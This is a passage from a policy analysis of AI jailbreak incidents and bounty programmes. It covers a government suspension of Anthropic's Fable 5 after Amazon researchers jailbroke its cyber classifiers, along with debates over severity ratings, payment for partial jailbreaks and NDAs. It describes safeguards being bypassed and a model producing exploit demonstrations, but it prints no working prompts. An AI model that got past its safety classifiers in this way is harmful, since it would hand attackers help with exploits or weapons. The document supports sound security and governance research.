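Sacks said that neither the partner nor the government accepted Anthropic's view that the jailbreak wasn't serious. He also found that view hard to reconcile with the company's warnings that Mythos was a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* notes that the basis for this was unclear.

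Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, sided with Anthropic after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked for help that defenders routinely need, and the model had given it. She was independent of the company, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

Anthropic then spent two weeks examining the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and many other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Even so, the company's rules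 list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should generally block, so describing the jailbreak as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" slightly understates how serious it was.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new classifier. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers thought highly of the same safeguards that its order had treated as inadequate.

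The repair may have removed little danger. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, which the company had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version could be used to discover software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them.

### What an agreed scale would have settled

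Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have rated CJS-0. It was apparently simple and easy to repeat, so it might have scored highly for ease of weaponisation and discoverability, but those scores don't count when the capability gain is zero. With an agreed scale, the argument would have been about whether other tools could do the same, which government testers could have checked within days.

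They would still have had to decide what "the same" meant. Moussouris wrote that Amazon's researchers had given Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities, according to another Fortune report (2026). Finding known flaws is a poor test of whether a model can find ones that nobody else can, so it is unsurprising that weaker models passed it too. Anthropic showed that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. To show that about the technique itself, someone would have had to try it on harder problems that the weaker models fail.

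Officials and Anthropic seem to have disagreed mainly about how to judge the jailbreak. Officials apparently considered the capabilities behind the safeguards, while Anthropic considered what the jailbreak had elicited. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos. Testing the jailbreak on hard problems would have addressed both concerns. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test.

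The draft scale also doesn't include evidence that someone is already using a jailbreak. If the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group had been sound, it would have mattered more than anything on the four axes. Graders could use their discretion to raise the level, but the draft doesn't make clear whether a government could do so if the developer objected.

A rating also doesn't determine what should happen next. Anthropic has promised to begin mitigation immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It has not said which level, if any, would lead it to withdraw a model. Two parties could agree that a jailbreak was CJS-2 and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, calls the export-control order unprecedented, so officials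 had no established threshold to apply either.

### Developers as their own graders

A developer would make fewer mistakes in judging a jailbreak than an outside grader with only a screenshot. Its logs show which model produced an answer, which is how Anthropic could say that some of Pliny's examples hadn't come from Fable 5. It can also run the model without its safeguards to see what the jailbreak failed to unlock, and it knows whether its monitoring flagged the account.

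But the developer also benefits from a low rating. The reward it saves is trivial, at most $35,000 in Anthropic's case. The June suspension showed that a company can lose its most advanced product for weeks because of a jailbreak, and this gives every developer a much stronger reason to avoid rating a report "critical". The incentive matters even if graders are honest, because many judgements are close. If staff resolve each one slightly in the company's favour, it will end up with a reassuring record.

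The other parties to the June dispute weren't neutral either. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to Claude and makes competing models. The administration had a long-running quarrel with Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's article questions whether a scale owned by the companies it rates is credible, and suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI, as did representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Moving the work to a neutral body would help, but the same companies would still be involved. The Frontier Model Forum's separate proposal could also lead to competing scales, which would let a developer choose the one that suits it.

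A blind comparison would use the developer's knowledge but remove some of its discretion over the rating. The developer would supply the jailbroken answers, along with answers to the same requests from weaker models and from people using ordinary tools. Outside experts cleared to see the dangerous material would rank the answers without knowing which was which. If they couldn't tell the jailbroken answers from the rest, the developer would have good evidence for a low rating. If someone had done this with Amazon's report, using difficult code as well as known flaws, Anthropic and the government would both have had a result that neither had graded.

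The same experts could regrade some of the reports a developer rejected, starting with near misses and narrow jailbreaks that revealed a single difficult step. A marking scheme built around universal jailbreaks is most likely to undervalue those reports. A random sample would be inefficient, because if one rejected report in 1,000 is serious, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

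## How partial successes are paid

A participant in a jailbreak bounty may work for weeks and find a technique that gets the model to answer six questions out of eight. Programmes differ in what they pay for this. If she expects to earn nothing, she may not report the technique, or may not enter at all.

### The payment rules

OpenAI reserves the main prize in its biological bounties for a complete success. In July 2025, it promised $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answers out of ChatGPT agent with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. It promised the same two prizes for GPT-5, but only the main prize for GPT-5.5. Someone who needed two prompts to get all five answers might have won $10,000 the year before, but could now get only one of the "smaller awards" that OpenAI may grant at its discretion. OpenAI kept the wording about smaller awards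 when it raised the main prize to $50,000 in July 2026, though the notice no longer limits the main prize to the first finder.

Anthropic has mostly used a sliding scale. In its first bounty, it offered up to $15,000 per report and paid more for each additional question answered. Sharma and colleagues don't give the scale, but it probably wasn't a flat $1,500 a question. At that rate, the nine reports with at least seven passing answers would have earned at least $94,500, which is more than the roughly $92,000 Anthropic spent on rewards, even without the other 104 reports. Either Anthropic paid proportionally less for an incomplete set, or it didn't pay for all nine in full, perhaps because some repeated the same technique.

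Outsiders could not have predicted these payments from the August 2024 announcement, in which Anthropic offered money for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks". By Anthropic's count, nobody found one. Under similar terms today, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It promises nothing for jailbreaks that aren't universal, but may still pay for them, as it did in 2024.

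| Programme | Full success | Promised for a partial success | Discretionary awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty, 2024 | Up to $15,000 per report | A share that rose with the number of questions answered | None reported |
| Anthropic's demonstration, February 2025 | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels by any means | $25,000 between two people |
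| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 for the first | $10,000 for the first team to get every answer with several prompts | Possible |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, original terms | $25,000 for the first | Nothing | Possible |
| OpenAI, continuing | $50,000 | Nothing | Possible |
| Anthropic, continuing | Up to $35,000 | Nothing | Not mentioned |

OpenAI can pay for partial successes at its discretion, but it doesn't guarantee payment. It may have made dozens of these awards without announcing them. A participant still has to decide whether to spend time on the work before she knows if OpenAI will pay her, and if it refuses, her NDA also prevents her from disclosing the refusal.

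### How $30,000 became $55,000

The best public example of discretionary payment is Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration. On the third day, Anthropic announced two prizes. Valen Tagliabue won $10,000 as the first person to pass all eight levels, and the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana also passed every level, but too late for the first prize and without a technique general enough for the second. Anthropic paid them anyway, in recognition of their effort, which raised the total from $30,000 to $55,000.

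Anthropic didn't publish how the two split the extra $25,000. They averaged $12,500, so at least one of them received more than Tagliabue, who had finished before them. Perhaps Anthropic paid more for Senft-Grupp's jailbreak because it was close to universal.

This was generous, but neither of them could have counted on the money while working. Anyone who gave up on the fifth day because the prizes seemed out of reach made a sensible decision given what they knew. Anthropic announced no award for two other people who passed seven of the eight levels, though it had offered money for incomplete sets in its first bounty.

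### What an attempt is worth

A participant who cares only about money can compare her expected winnings with the value of her time. If she has a chance *p* of winning a prize *V*, and spends *h* hours that could have earned her *w* dollars each, her expected gain is *pV* − *wh*.

Suppose the prize is $50,000 and a participant plans to work for 50 hours, about the average for the people who passed every level of the demonstration. At $100 an hour, her time is worth $5,000, so she needs a 10% chance of winning to break even. With a $25,000 prize, she would need a 20% chance.

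In the table, she has a 15% chance of a full success and a 35% chance of a partial one. Under a first-finder rule, there is also a 40% chance that someone else succeeds before she does. These numbers are all invented.

| Payment rule | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 for any full success | 0.15 × $50,000 − $5,000 | $2,500 |
| $50,000 for the first full success only | 0.15 × 0.6 × $50,000 − $5,000 | −$500 |
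| The same, plus a guaranteed $5,000 for a partial success | −$500 + 0.35 × $5,000 | $1,250 |
| The same, but she thinks the company will pay the $5,000 only one time in five | −$500 + 0.35 × 0.2 × $5,000 | −$150 |

The first-finder rule turns a worthwhile project into a losing one for the researcher. A guaranteed partial award makes it worthwhile again, but a discretionary one doesn't, because she discounts it so heavily. If the company always pays the $5,000 anyway, it spends as much as it would under a guarantee but creates only a fifth of the incentive. A developer that intends to pay for partial successes should say so in advance.

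Even a 15% chance of winning is optimistic for most people. In the demonstration, only one of the 339 entrants who passed at least the first question had a clear universal jailbreak. At that rate, a $50,000 prize is worth about $147 to an average entrant, or an hour and a half of her time. The cost may also be much higher than $5,000. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Someone who had to spend that much would need at least a 28% chance of winning $50,000 to break even, or a 40% chance of winning Anthropic's $35,000. These calculations leave out curiosity and reputation, which are presumably why many people enter.

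Contest theory, the economics of competition for prizes, suggests another problem with first-finder rules. In a standard model, the Tullock contest, a prize worth *V* is awarded as in a raffle where each dollar's worth of effort earns one ticket. Each entrant chooses an effort *x* to maximise *Vx*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*, where *X* is everyone else's combined effort. If *n* equally skilled people compete, each puts in *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

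For a $50,000 prize and time worth $100 an hour, ten entrants would work 45 hours each and forty would work about 12. Total work would rise only slightly, from 450 hours to about 490. Nobody passed every level of the demonstration in under 33 hours, so forty people working about 12 hours each might well find nothing. In the model, somebody always wins, which makes it too optimistic about jailbreak bounties. It also doesn't fit ordinary software bounties, where a newcomer can earn money by finding a different bug. That may partly explain why Maillart and colleagues found that programmes with more researchers received more bugs.

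A first-finder rule can also give a participant a reason to keep a partial success to herself. If she has six answers out of eight and thinks she has a 20% chance of getting the other two, her technique is worth up to $10,000 to her in expected winnings from the main prize. If she reports it, the developer may fix the flaw and end her chance of winning that prize. She does better by waiting unless she expects an award of about $10,000 for what she has already found.

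### Jailbreaks and software flaws at OpenAI

A skilled researcher could also spend those 50 hours looking for flaws in OpenAI's software, for which the company raised its rewards in November 2026. Help Net Security reports that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The ceiling of almost $172,000 comes from applying three bonus multipliers to the top base reward. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives two of them, 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The total implies that the third, for loyalty to the programme, is also 1.15.

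By that standard, $50,000 for a jailbreak looks low, but the maximum reward is an unusual case. The jailbreak reward is more than the base reward for an ordinary critical flaw, and close to the $51,577, including bonuses, in OpenAI's example of a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, according to Clubic. Before the increase, the security firm Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

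A software flaw that opens other people's accounts harms those people as soon as someone uses it, while a jailbreak causes mass harm only if its user can carry out a long and difficult project. Engineers can also usually fix the software flaw for good. Finding the two takes different skills, and nobody has published how many hours a typical winner of either reward puts in, so the reward amounts don't show whether looking for flaws or jailbreaks is the better use of a researcher's time.

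The programmes differ more in how they treat lesser findings. OpenAI's software bounty has separate reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, so someone who misses the top category still knows roughly what to expect. Its biological bounty has only one published amount. Graded rewards are normal in software. *BountyBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on real vulnerabilities, uses flaws that earned their finders between $40 and $30,485.

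A participant also cannot count on submitting a narrow jailbreak to another OpenAI program. In March 2026, the company opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for other kinds of misuse (OpenAI, 2026), with rewards of up to $7,500 according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns. It may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

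### What a developer loses

Partial successes can give early warning of complete ones. The Decoder reported that on 9 February 2025, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels of the demonstration, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Someone had found one by the time the demonstration closed the next day. This is a single case, and it gave only a day's notice. On a live system, the last step might take an attacker weeks, and the developer could use that time to repair the flaw.

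Lesser findings can also be dangerous in combination, as software bugs often are. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* describes an unreleased Anthropic model that combined four bugs, each of which may do little damage alone, to get past several layers of protection in Chrome. The claim is Anthropic's own, and no one has independently repeated the tests. Jailbreaks may be harder to chain than software bugs, but an attacker can use different ones for different questions. The developer may never notice the danger if the people who find these jailbreaks don't report them.

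If participants report only universal jailbreaks, the loss that is easiest to measure is evidence of how close other attempts came. Cunningham and colleagues compare versions of Anthropic's classifiers mainly by how often participants found high-risk vulnerabilities, and 16 of the 21 they counted were not universal. Participants found no universal jailbreaks in the bounties for the last two versions. Without reports of the partial ones, Anthropic would have had no evidence from those rounds that one version might be stronger than the other.

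Participants attack the model through accounts that the developer can monitor, so the developer can search the logs for successes that nobody reported, which software companies often can't do. Anthropic's successful experiment in retraining a classifier used prompts from its first bounty, which nobody won. But logs are a poor substitute for a report. They contain hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the developer can't tell from them why an attempt worked, what the participant planned to try next, or what she tested on another company's model.

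### Reasons for a high bar

Paying for every partial success would be expensive, and much of the money would go to the least useful findings. At a flat $1,500 per answer, Anthropic's first bounty would have paid over $45,000 for answers to the easiest question and $6,000 for answers to the hardest, which only four reports answered.

A flat rate also lets a participant who has a universal jailbreak submit it in pieces without losing money. If a $50,000 prize pays $6,250 for each of eight answers, two techniques that each get four answers cost as much in total as one universal jailbreak. If the rules set a minimum payment per report, the participant might even gain by splitting the work.

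People also adapt to whatever the developer measures. Sharma and colleagues found that the most severe reports in the first bounty succeeded mainly by exploiting the marking scheme rather than defeating the safeguards. They believe many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than those of a model without safeguards. Paying for every extra point gives people more reason to exploit the marking scheme, although a single prize with a pass mark still gives them some.

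OpenAI has a different objection, that it can't always act on what people find. When it launched its software bounty, with a top reward of $20,000, it excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. ITPro's *Open AI targets AI misuse crackdown with new bug bounty program* reports a similar position in the Safety Bug Bounty, where OpenAI says it wants to reward bug fixes and can't pay for suggestions about general improvements. This is reasonable for problems like a chatbot that swears, but less convincing for a biological jailbreak, since developers can train a classifier on a technique that works on only some of the questions.

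Trivial reports seem to be a smaller problem when the developer vets participants. Anthropic's first bounty paid for partial successes, but Sharma and colleagues excluded only 28 reports as not applicable.

### Better ways to pay

Developers could keep a high bar for the largest prize and still publish what they pay for partial successes. For example, the payment could rise with the square of the share of questions answered. With a $50,000 prize and eight questions, four answers would earn $12,500, six would earn $28,125 and all eight would earn the full prize. This would discourage researchers from splitting their findings, since two reports with three answers each would earn about $14,000 in total, half of what one report with all six would earn.

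A scale based on the number of answers still undervalues a narrow jailbreak that reveals one critical step. A second kind of milestone could be based on Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technique is rated severe only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere or saves them a lot of skill, time or money. A bounty could pay a fixed sum for any answer that meets this standard, however few questions the technique works on. The standard is harder to apply in biology, so the developer would need experts to judge the claims, but it would exclude most trivial reports.

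A top-up rule could stop participants from holding back a promising technique, which milestones would not do. Someone who reports six answers would collect the partial award at once, keep access to an unrepaired copy of the system for a month or two, and receive the rest of the prize if she finds the last two. When OpenAI raised its software rewards, it promised a different kind of top-up, paying the difference to people whose awards from the previous 30 days would have been higher under the new ranges.

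A stipend would pay people to search, whether or not they found anything. Anthropic came close to this in its first bounty, when it paid participants $50 for each survey about how long they had worked, whatever they answered. Paying 100 people $50 an hour for 20 hours each would cost $100,000, roughly as much as that whole bounty, and would give the developer 2,000 hours of searching and a written account of what had failed. A null result would then mean more, because the developer would know what people had tried. Some participants might do as little as possible for the money. The developer would see the worst cases in usage logs, and a prize on top of the stipend would give everyone a reason to keep trying.

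Shared credit suits findings that matter only in combination. *BountyBench* describes a precedent in the Internet Bug Bounty, which splits rewards for flaws in open-source software, giving 80% to the person who found the flaw and 20% to the project that fixes it. A jailbreak bounty could divide a prize between two participants whose techniques together answer every question. Because of secrecy, the two may not know about each other, so the developer would have to look for matches. This should be manageable, since 20 partial techniques make only 190 pairs and software can compare which questions each technique answers.

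Finally, a participant who thinks the developer has undervalued her report could appeal to someone outside the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions an appeal in its public terms. Three experts each spending two hours on a case at $150 an hour would cost $900, which is affordable if only reports that meet a minimum standard qualify. But an appeal would achieve little under the present rules, which leave payment to the company's discretion. The milestones would have to come first, so that a reviewer could check the company's decision against a published scale.

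## What non-disclosure agreements do to reporting

A participant who thinks a developer has misjudged her jailbreak can't publish it for others to judge, because she signed an NDA before she saw the questions. The NDA keeps dangerous material away from people who would misuse it, but it also covers facts that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, such as how often the developer rejects reports.

### What the agreements cover

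OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5 bounty covered all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications, and the company used the same wording for GPT-5.5. Because the NDA covers communications, a participant can't show anyone the message in which OpenAI turned down her report or explained the size of her award. In its July 2026 notice for the continuing programme, OpenAI mentions an NDA but doesn't describe it.

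Anthropic allows participants to reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even one that has been fixed. They must also keep quiet about the question set, the classifiers and other safeguards, the models they tested, the identity of other participants and anything else to do with the programme.

Anthropic isn't bound by the same limits. It may use, store, share and publish whatever a participant submits, indefinitely and "without further obligation" to her. It could write a paper about her technique without crediting her, and she would need its consent to say the technique was hers. In its ordinary software bounty, Anthropic promises to credit researchers in its public disclosures if they agree. The jailbreak programme's public terms don't include that promise, although Anthropic did name the winners of its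 2025 demonstration.

All of this comes from the companies' public summaries. The contracts may contain exceptions, such as one for answering a court order, but neither company mentions any.

### The case for secrecy

A jailbreak is often just text, so anyone who sees one can use it within minutes, while the developer may need days or months to repair the flaw. An attacker who used it before the repair could keep the answers afterward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize the current NDAs, accept that a powerful jailbreak isn't safe to post on social media, because bad actors could use it before the developer fixes it.

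Keeping the details of a jailbreak private can be worthwhile even after a developer fixes it. The best argument for this is probably that the same technique may still work on other models. When Anthropic blocks a technique, it protects only Claude, not competitors' models, and no one can fix the copies of a freely downloadable model that people already have.

The questions and answers are sensitive too. An accurate answer about a weapon is dangerous whichever model produced it, even after the developer fixes that model. A well-chosen question can show which steps experts consider difficult. If the questions leaked, later participants could tailor a technique to them, and the developer would need experts to write a new set.

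Details of the safeguards can help attackers as well. The UK AISI's testers had inside information about how OpenAI's monitoring worked when they broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in every round. They were also very experienced, so it is hard to know how much the information helped. Anthropic evidently doesn't think all such details are dangerous, since it has published two long papers about the design of its classifiers.

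Developers may also share more with participants who sign an NDA. Without one, a company might refuse to show them the questions or give them test accounts, which would make the bounty less effective. This seems plausible, although neither company has said what it would withhold without an NDA.

Each of these reasons applies to particular information, and some of them expire.

| Information | Reason for secrecy | When the reason ends |
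|---|---|---|
| A working prompt | Others could copy it | After repair, unless it works on other models |
| Harmful answers | They help an attacker wherever they came from | Possibly never |
| The question set | It may reveal the difficult steps, and a leak spoils the test | When the developer retires the questions, if they are harmless in themselves |
| Details of the safeguards | They help attackers plan | When the developer replaces those safeguards |
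| The fact that someone found a universal jailbreak | It may encourage others to look for it | Usually after repair |
| The fact that the developer rejected a report | Very little, if the technique stays private | Almost immediately |

The public terms treat all six the same way and give no end date for any of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore argue that the NDAs do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. Their argument is fair for the last two rows but much less convincing for the first two, where a company would want silence even if it didn't care about its reputation.

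### What secrecy costs

The terms themselves are public, but their effects mostly are not, so several of the costs that critics describe are inferences.

| Cost | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers decline to join | A few people have objected publicly | Enough good researchers stay away to weaken the bounties |
| Rejected or unpaid findings stay secret | The terms make no exception for them | A serious finding has gone unrepaired as a result |
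| Other developers aren't told | The public terms don't clearly allow participants to tell them | A developer has left a flaw open as a result |
| Governments aren't told | The public terms don't clearly allow this either | Officials have missed a real danger |
| The public sees only what the developer releases | OpenAI appears to have released no bounty results, and Anthropic only some | The unreleased results are worse |

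Much of the evidence that NDAs deter researchers comes from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, users there were largely critical of the GPT-5.5 bounty. They complained that the NDA silenced participants, that people who had signed could do nothing if OpenAI rejected their work, and that everyone else had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. One wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

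Comments like these can't show how many people an NDA deters. Annoyed people are more likely to comment, many of them had probably never planned to enter, and some may have complained and then applied. Others disliked the $25,000 reward or the rule that only one person could win it, so they might have stayed away even without an NDA. OpenAI has also required an NDA in every round, so there is no round without one for comparison.

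Still, there is a good economic reason to expect NDAs to deter some researchers. Most participants won't win the main prize, and for them the right to publish may be the most valuable part of a bounty. Suppose a researcher thinks she has a 10% chance of winning and a 50% chance of finding something worth writing about. If an article would be worth $2,000 to her in reputation and future work, the NDA costs her $1,000 on average. To offset that, the developer would have to raise the prize by $10,000.

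Signing an NDA would be a greater drawback for an academic who needs publications than for a contractor who never publishes, for whom it would make almost no difference. NDAs therefore probably change which kinds of people take part, as well as how many. If the people who stay away have unusual methods, a bounty that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety, even if many others take part.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later read Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article why researchers would accept such terms for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" when the company may never pay them. One answer is that participants in a jailbreak bounty receive a set of questions, permission to attack the model and, from Anthropic, a free test account, all of which they need to search properly.

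Her objection is much stronger when someone has already found a jailbreak independently. That person has the information the developer wants, and joining the programme would only restrict what they can do with it. Anthropic says its bounty is partly meant to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through a central channel, but its rule against disclosure doesn't exempt jailbreaks that were public before the participant reported them. Anthropic presumably wouldn't punish someone for discussing a post that thousands of people had read, but a cautious researcher might still avoid the risk.

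No public example has emerged of an NDA keeping secret a serious finding that a developer had rejected. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the person best placed to reveal it would breach their contract by doing so.

#### Telling other developers and governments

A participant who finds that her jailbreak works on both Claude and a competitor's model may not know whether she is allowed to warn the competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous. The flaw in the other model is separate, and she might have found it using her own account, but describing it would also reveal the jailbreak she submitted to Anthropic. She can ask for consent, though neither company promises to give it or to reply by a set date.

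Anthropic has solved this problem in its software bounty, where it tells researchers in the rules that they are free to report similar flaws to other organisations and that it will never try to stop them. Adding the same sentence to the rules of the biological programme would let a participant warn another developer privately.

Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement between its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Anthropic passes on every jailbreak that might affect the others, restricting what participants can disclose does little harm to those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement, which would help to show whether this happens.

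Governments have other sources, since the UK and US institutes test some models themselves. But the Fable 5 suspension shows that a government's response can depend on whether the finder is free to speak. Amazon called US officials about its researchers' report, and the government restricted the model the next day. A bounty participant with a similar finding about biology would apparently have needed Anthropic's permission to contact officials.

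In June, requiring Anthropic's permission before anyone reported the jailbreak to the government might have helped, because Anthropic could have shown officials before they acted that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. With a more dangerous jailbreak, the same requirement would let the company that stood to lose its product decide when the government heard about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an exception for reports to designated officials, which would remove that conflict of interest. Officials would then need experts who could check a report quickly, or the exception might lead to more hasty suspensions.

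#### What the public can check

An NDA leaves the developer as the only source for a bounty's results. OpenAI could announce how many people had won its biological bounty, but participants couldn't supply the number themselves or correct the company if its account were incomplete.

Anthropic's record shows why this matters even when a company publishes a lot. For example, we know about the outside experts' universal jailbreaks of its two-stage classifiers only because Anthropic's researchers mentioned them in a footnote. If they hadn't, a participant who knew about the jailbreaks might not have been allowed to mention them.

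### Where people can report without signing

Someone who refuses to sign an NDA can't simply report a biological jailbreak through a developer's ordinary bounty instead. OpenAI's public safety bounty, for instance, refers people with jailbreaks to the company's private programmes, which require an NDA.

Few companies accept jailbreaks in their public programmes. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle vulnerability reports. It found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted them and eight excluded them. By comparison, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted such reports.

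Eight companies said they excluded AI problems because some reports showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because they couldn't reliably reproduce the problem. Piao and colleagues could see only public policies, and a company that excludes jailbreaks in public may still pay for them in private, as OpenAI does.

The pattern also holds among the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) listed no bounty for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that Meta limited its programmes to privacy and security issues.

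Anthropic offers more ways to report a jailbreak than most developers do. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form on which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The page doesn't mention an NDA, but it also doesn't mention payment or promise a reply or a fix by a certain date. For other jailbreaks, the company gives an email address in the rules of its software bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go a bit too far when they claim that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty, or won't agree to permanent silence, has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak directly to a developer.

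Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak there without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the greater openness is due to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since the channel opened soon after the government's action against Fable 5.

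The timing supports them, but the subjects also differ. Cybersecurity researchers have long published flaws, partly because defenders can use the reports to protect their own systems. If an answer about a pathogen were published, most defenders would have no comparable fix to install. This difference could justify stricter rules on publishing biological answers, but it wouldn't explain why participants can't say how many universal jailbreaks they have found.

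#### Google's reasons

Google, which makes the Gemini models, has explained more fully than most companies why it excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to judge. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

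The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session makes sense when a user has persuaded a chatbot to swear, but it fails for biological weapons, where the user is the attacker and the victims may never have used the model. Identifying duplicates is difficult, but Anthropic has to do it whenever it decides whether a jailbreak is novel. Even if the supply of jailbreaks is infinite, a developer can benefit from a report without preventing every jailbreak. When Anthropic experimented with prompts from its first bounty, it found that retraining a classifier on earlier attacks could stop most of the later ones.

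Google kept the exclusion when it launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025, which offered up to $20,000 for other kinds of flaw. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with a model's content and asks people to report them through the feedback tools in its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. A separate form for legal complaints carried a warning that submitting it didn't guarantee any action. Neither tool had a place to describe the technique, and Google would need that description to fix the flaw instead of blocking one answer.

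Google's terms for the bugs it accepts are more open than those of either biological bounty. Google requires reasonable notice before publication, but says "we buy bugs, not silence" and that it doesn't try to control which issues researchers disclose. It also said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks. A developer can evidently pay for AI flaws without requiring permanent secrecy, although the flaws Google pays for are not instructions for causing mass harm.

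#### An unanswered report

xAI, now known as SpaceXAI, also keeps jailbreaks out of its paid bounty. In its published security instructions, xAI directs reports about them to an email address for its safety team, while critical security flaws can earn $10,000 to $20,000.

Barton-Cooper says he used this address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He says he included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI may have read the report and fixed the flaw without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing can't know that, and may decide to publish the jailbreak to force a response.

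Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits might explain such silence. A developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, which could later help someone prove negligence. This explanation is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that such fear influenced xAI. Nor does it stop every developer from acknowledging reports, since Anthropic and OpenAI create the same kind of record each time they accept a bounty report.

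Researchers can take a jailbreak to a third party instead. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails, at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's top biological reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many researchers publish on the social network X. If NDAs lead more people to publish, they could cause some of the leaks they are meant to prevent. Nobody has measured how often NDAs have this effect.

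### Legal risk and safe harbour

Someone who looks for jailbreaks without permission usually breaks the developer's usage policy. She could lose her account and, at least in theory, face legal action. Software companies often offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against them if they follow certain rules.

Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI problems and 18% of those that didn't. Only 48 of the 168 policies mentioned AI, so about 54 companies had the clause, roughly a fifth of the full sample of 264. Mentioning AI probably didn't cause the difference. Companies with more developed policies were more likely to include almost everything the researchers looked for, from response times to rules for testing.

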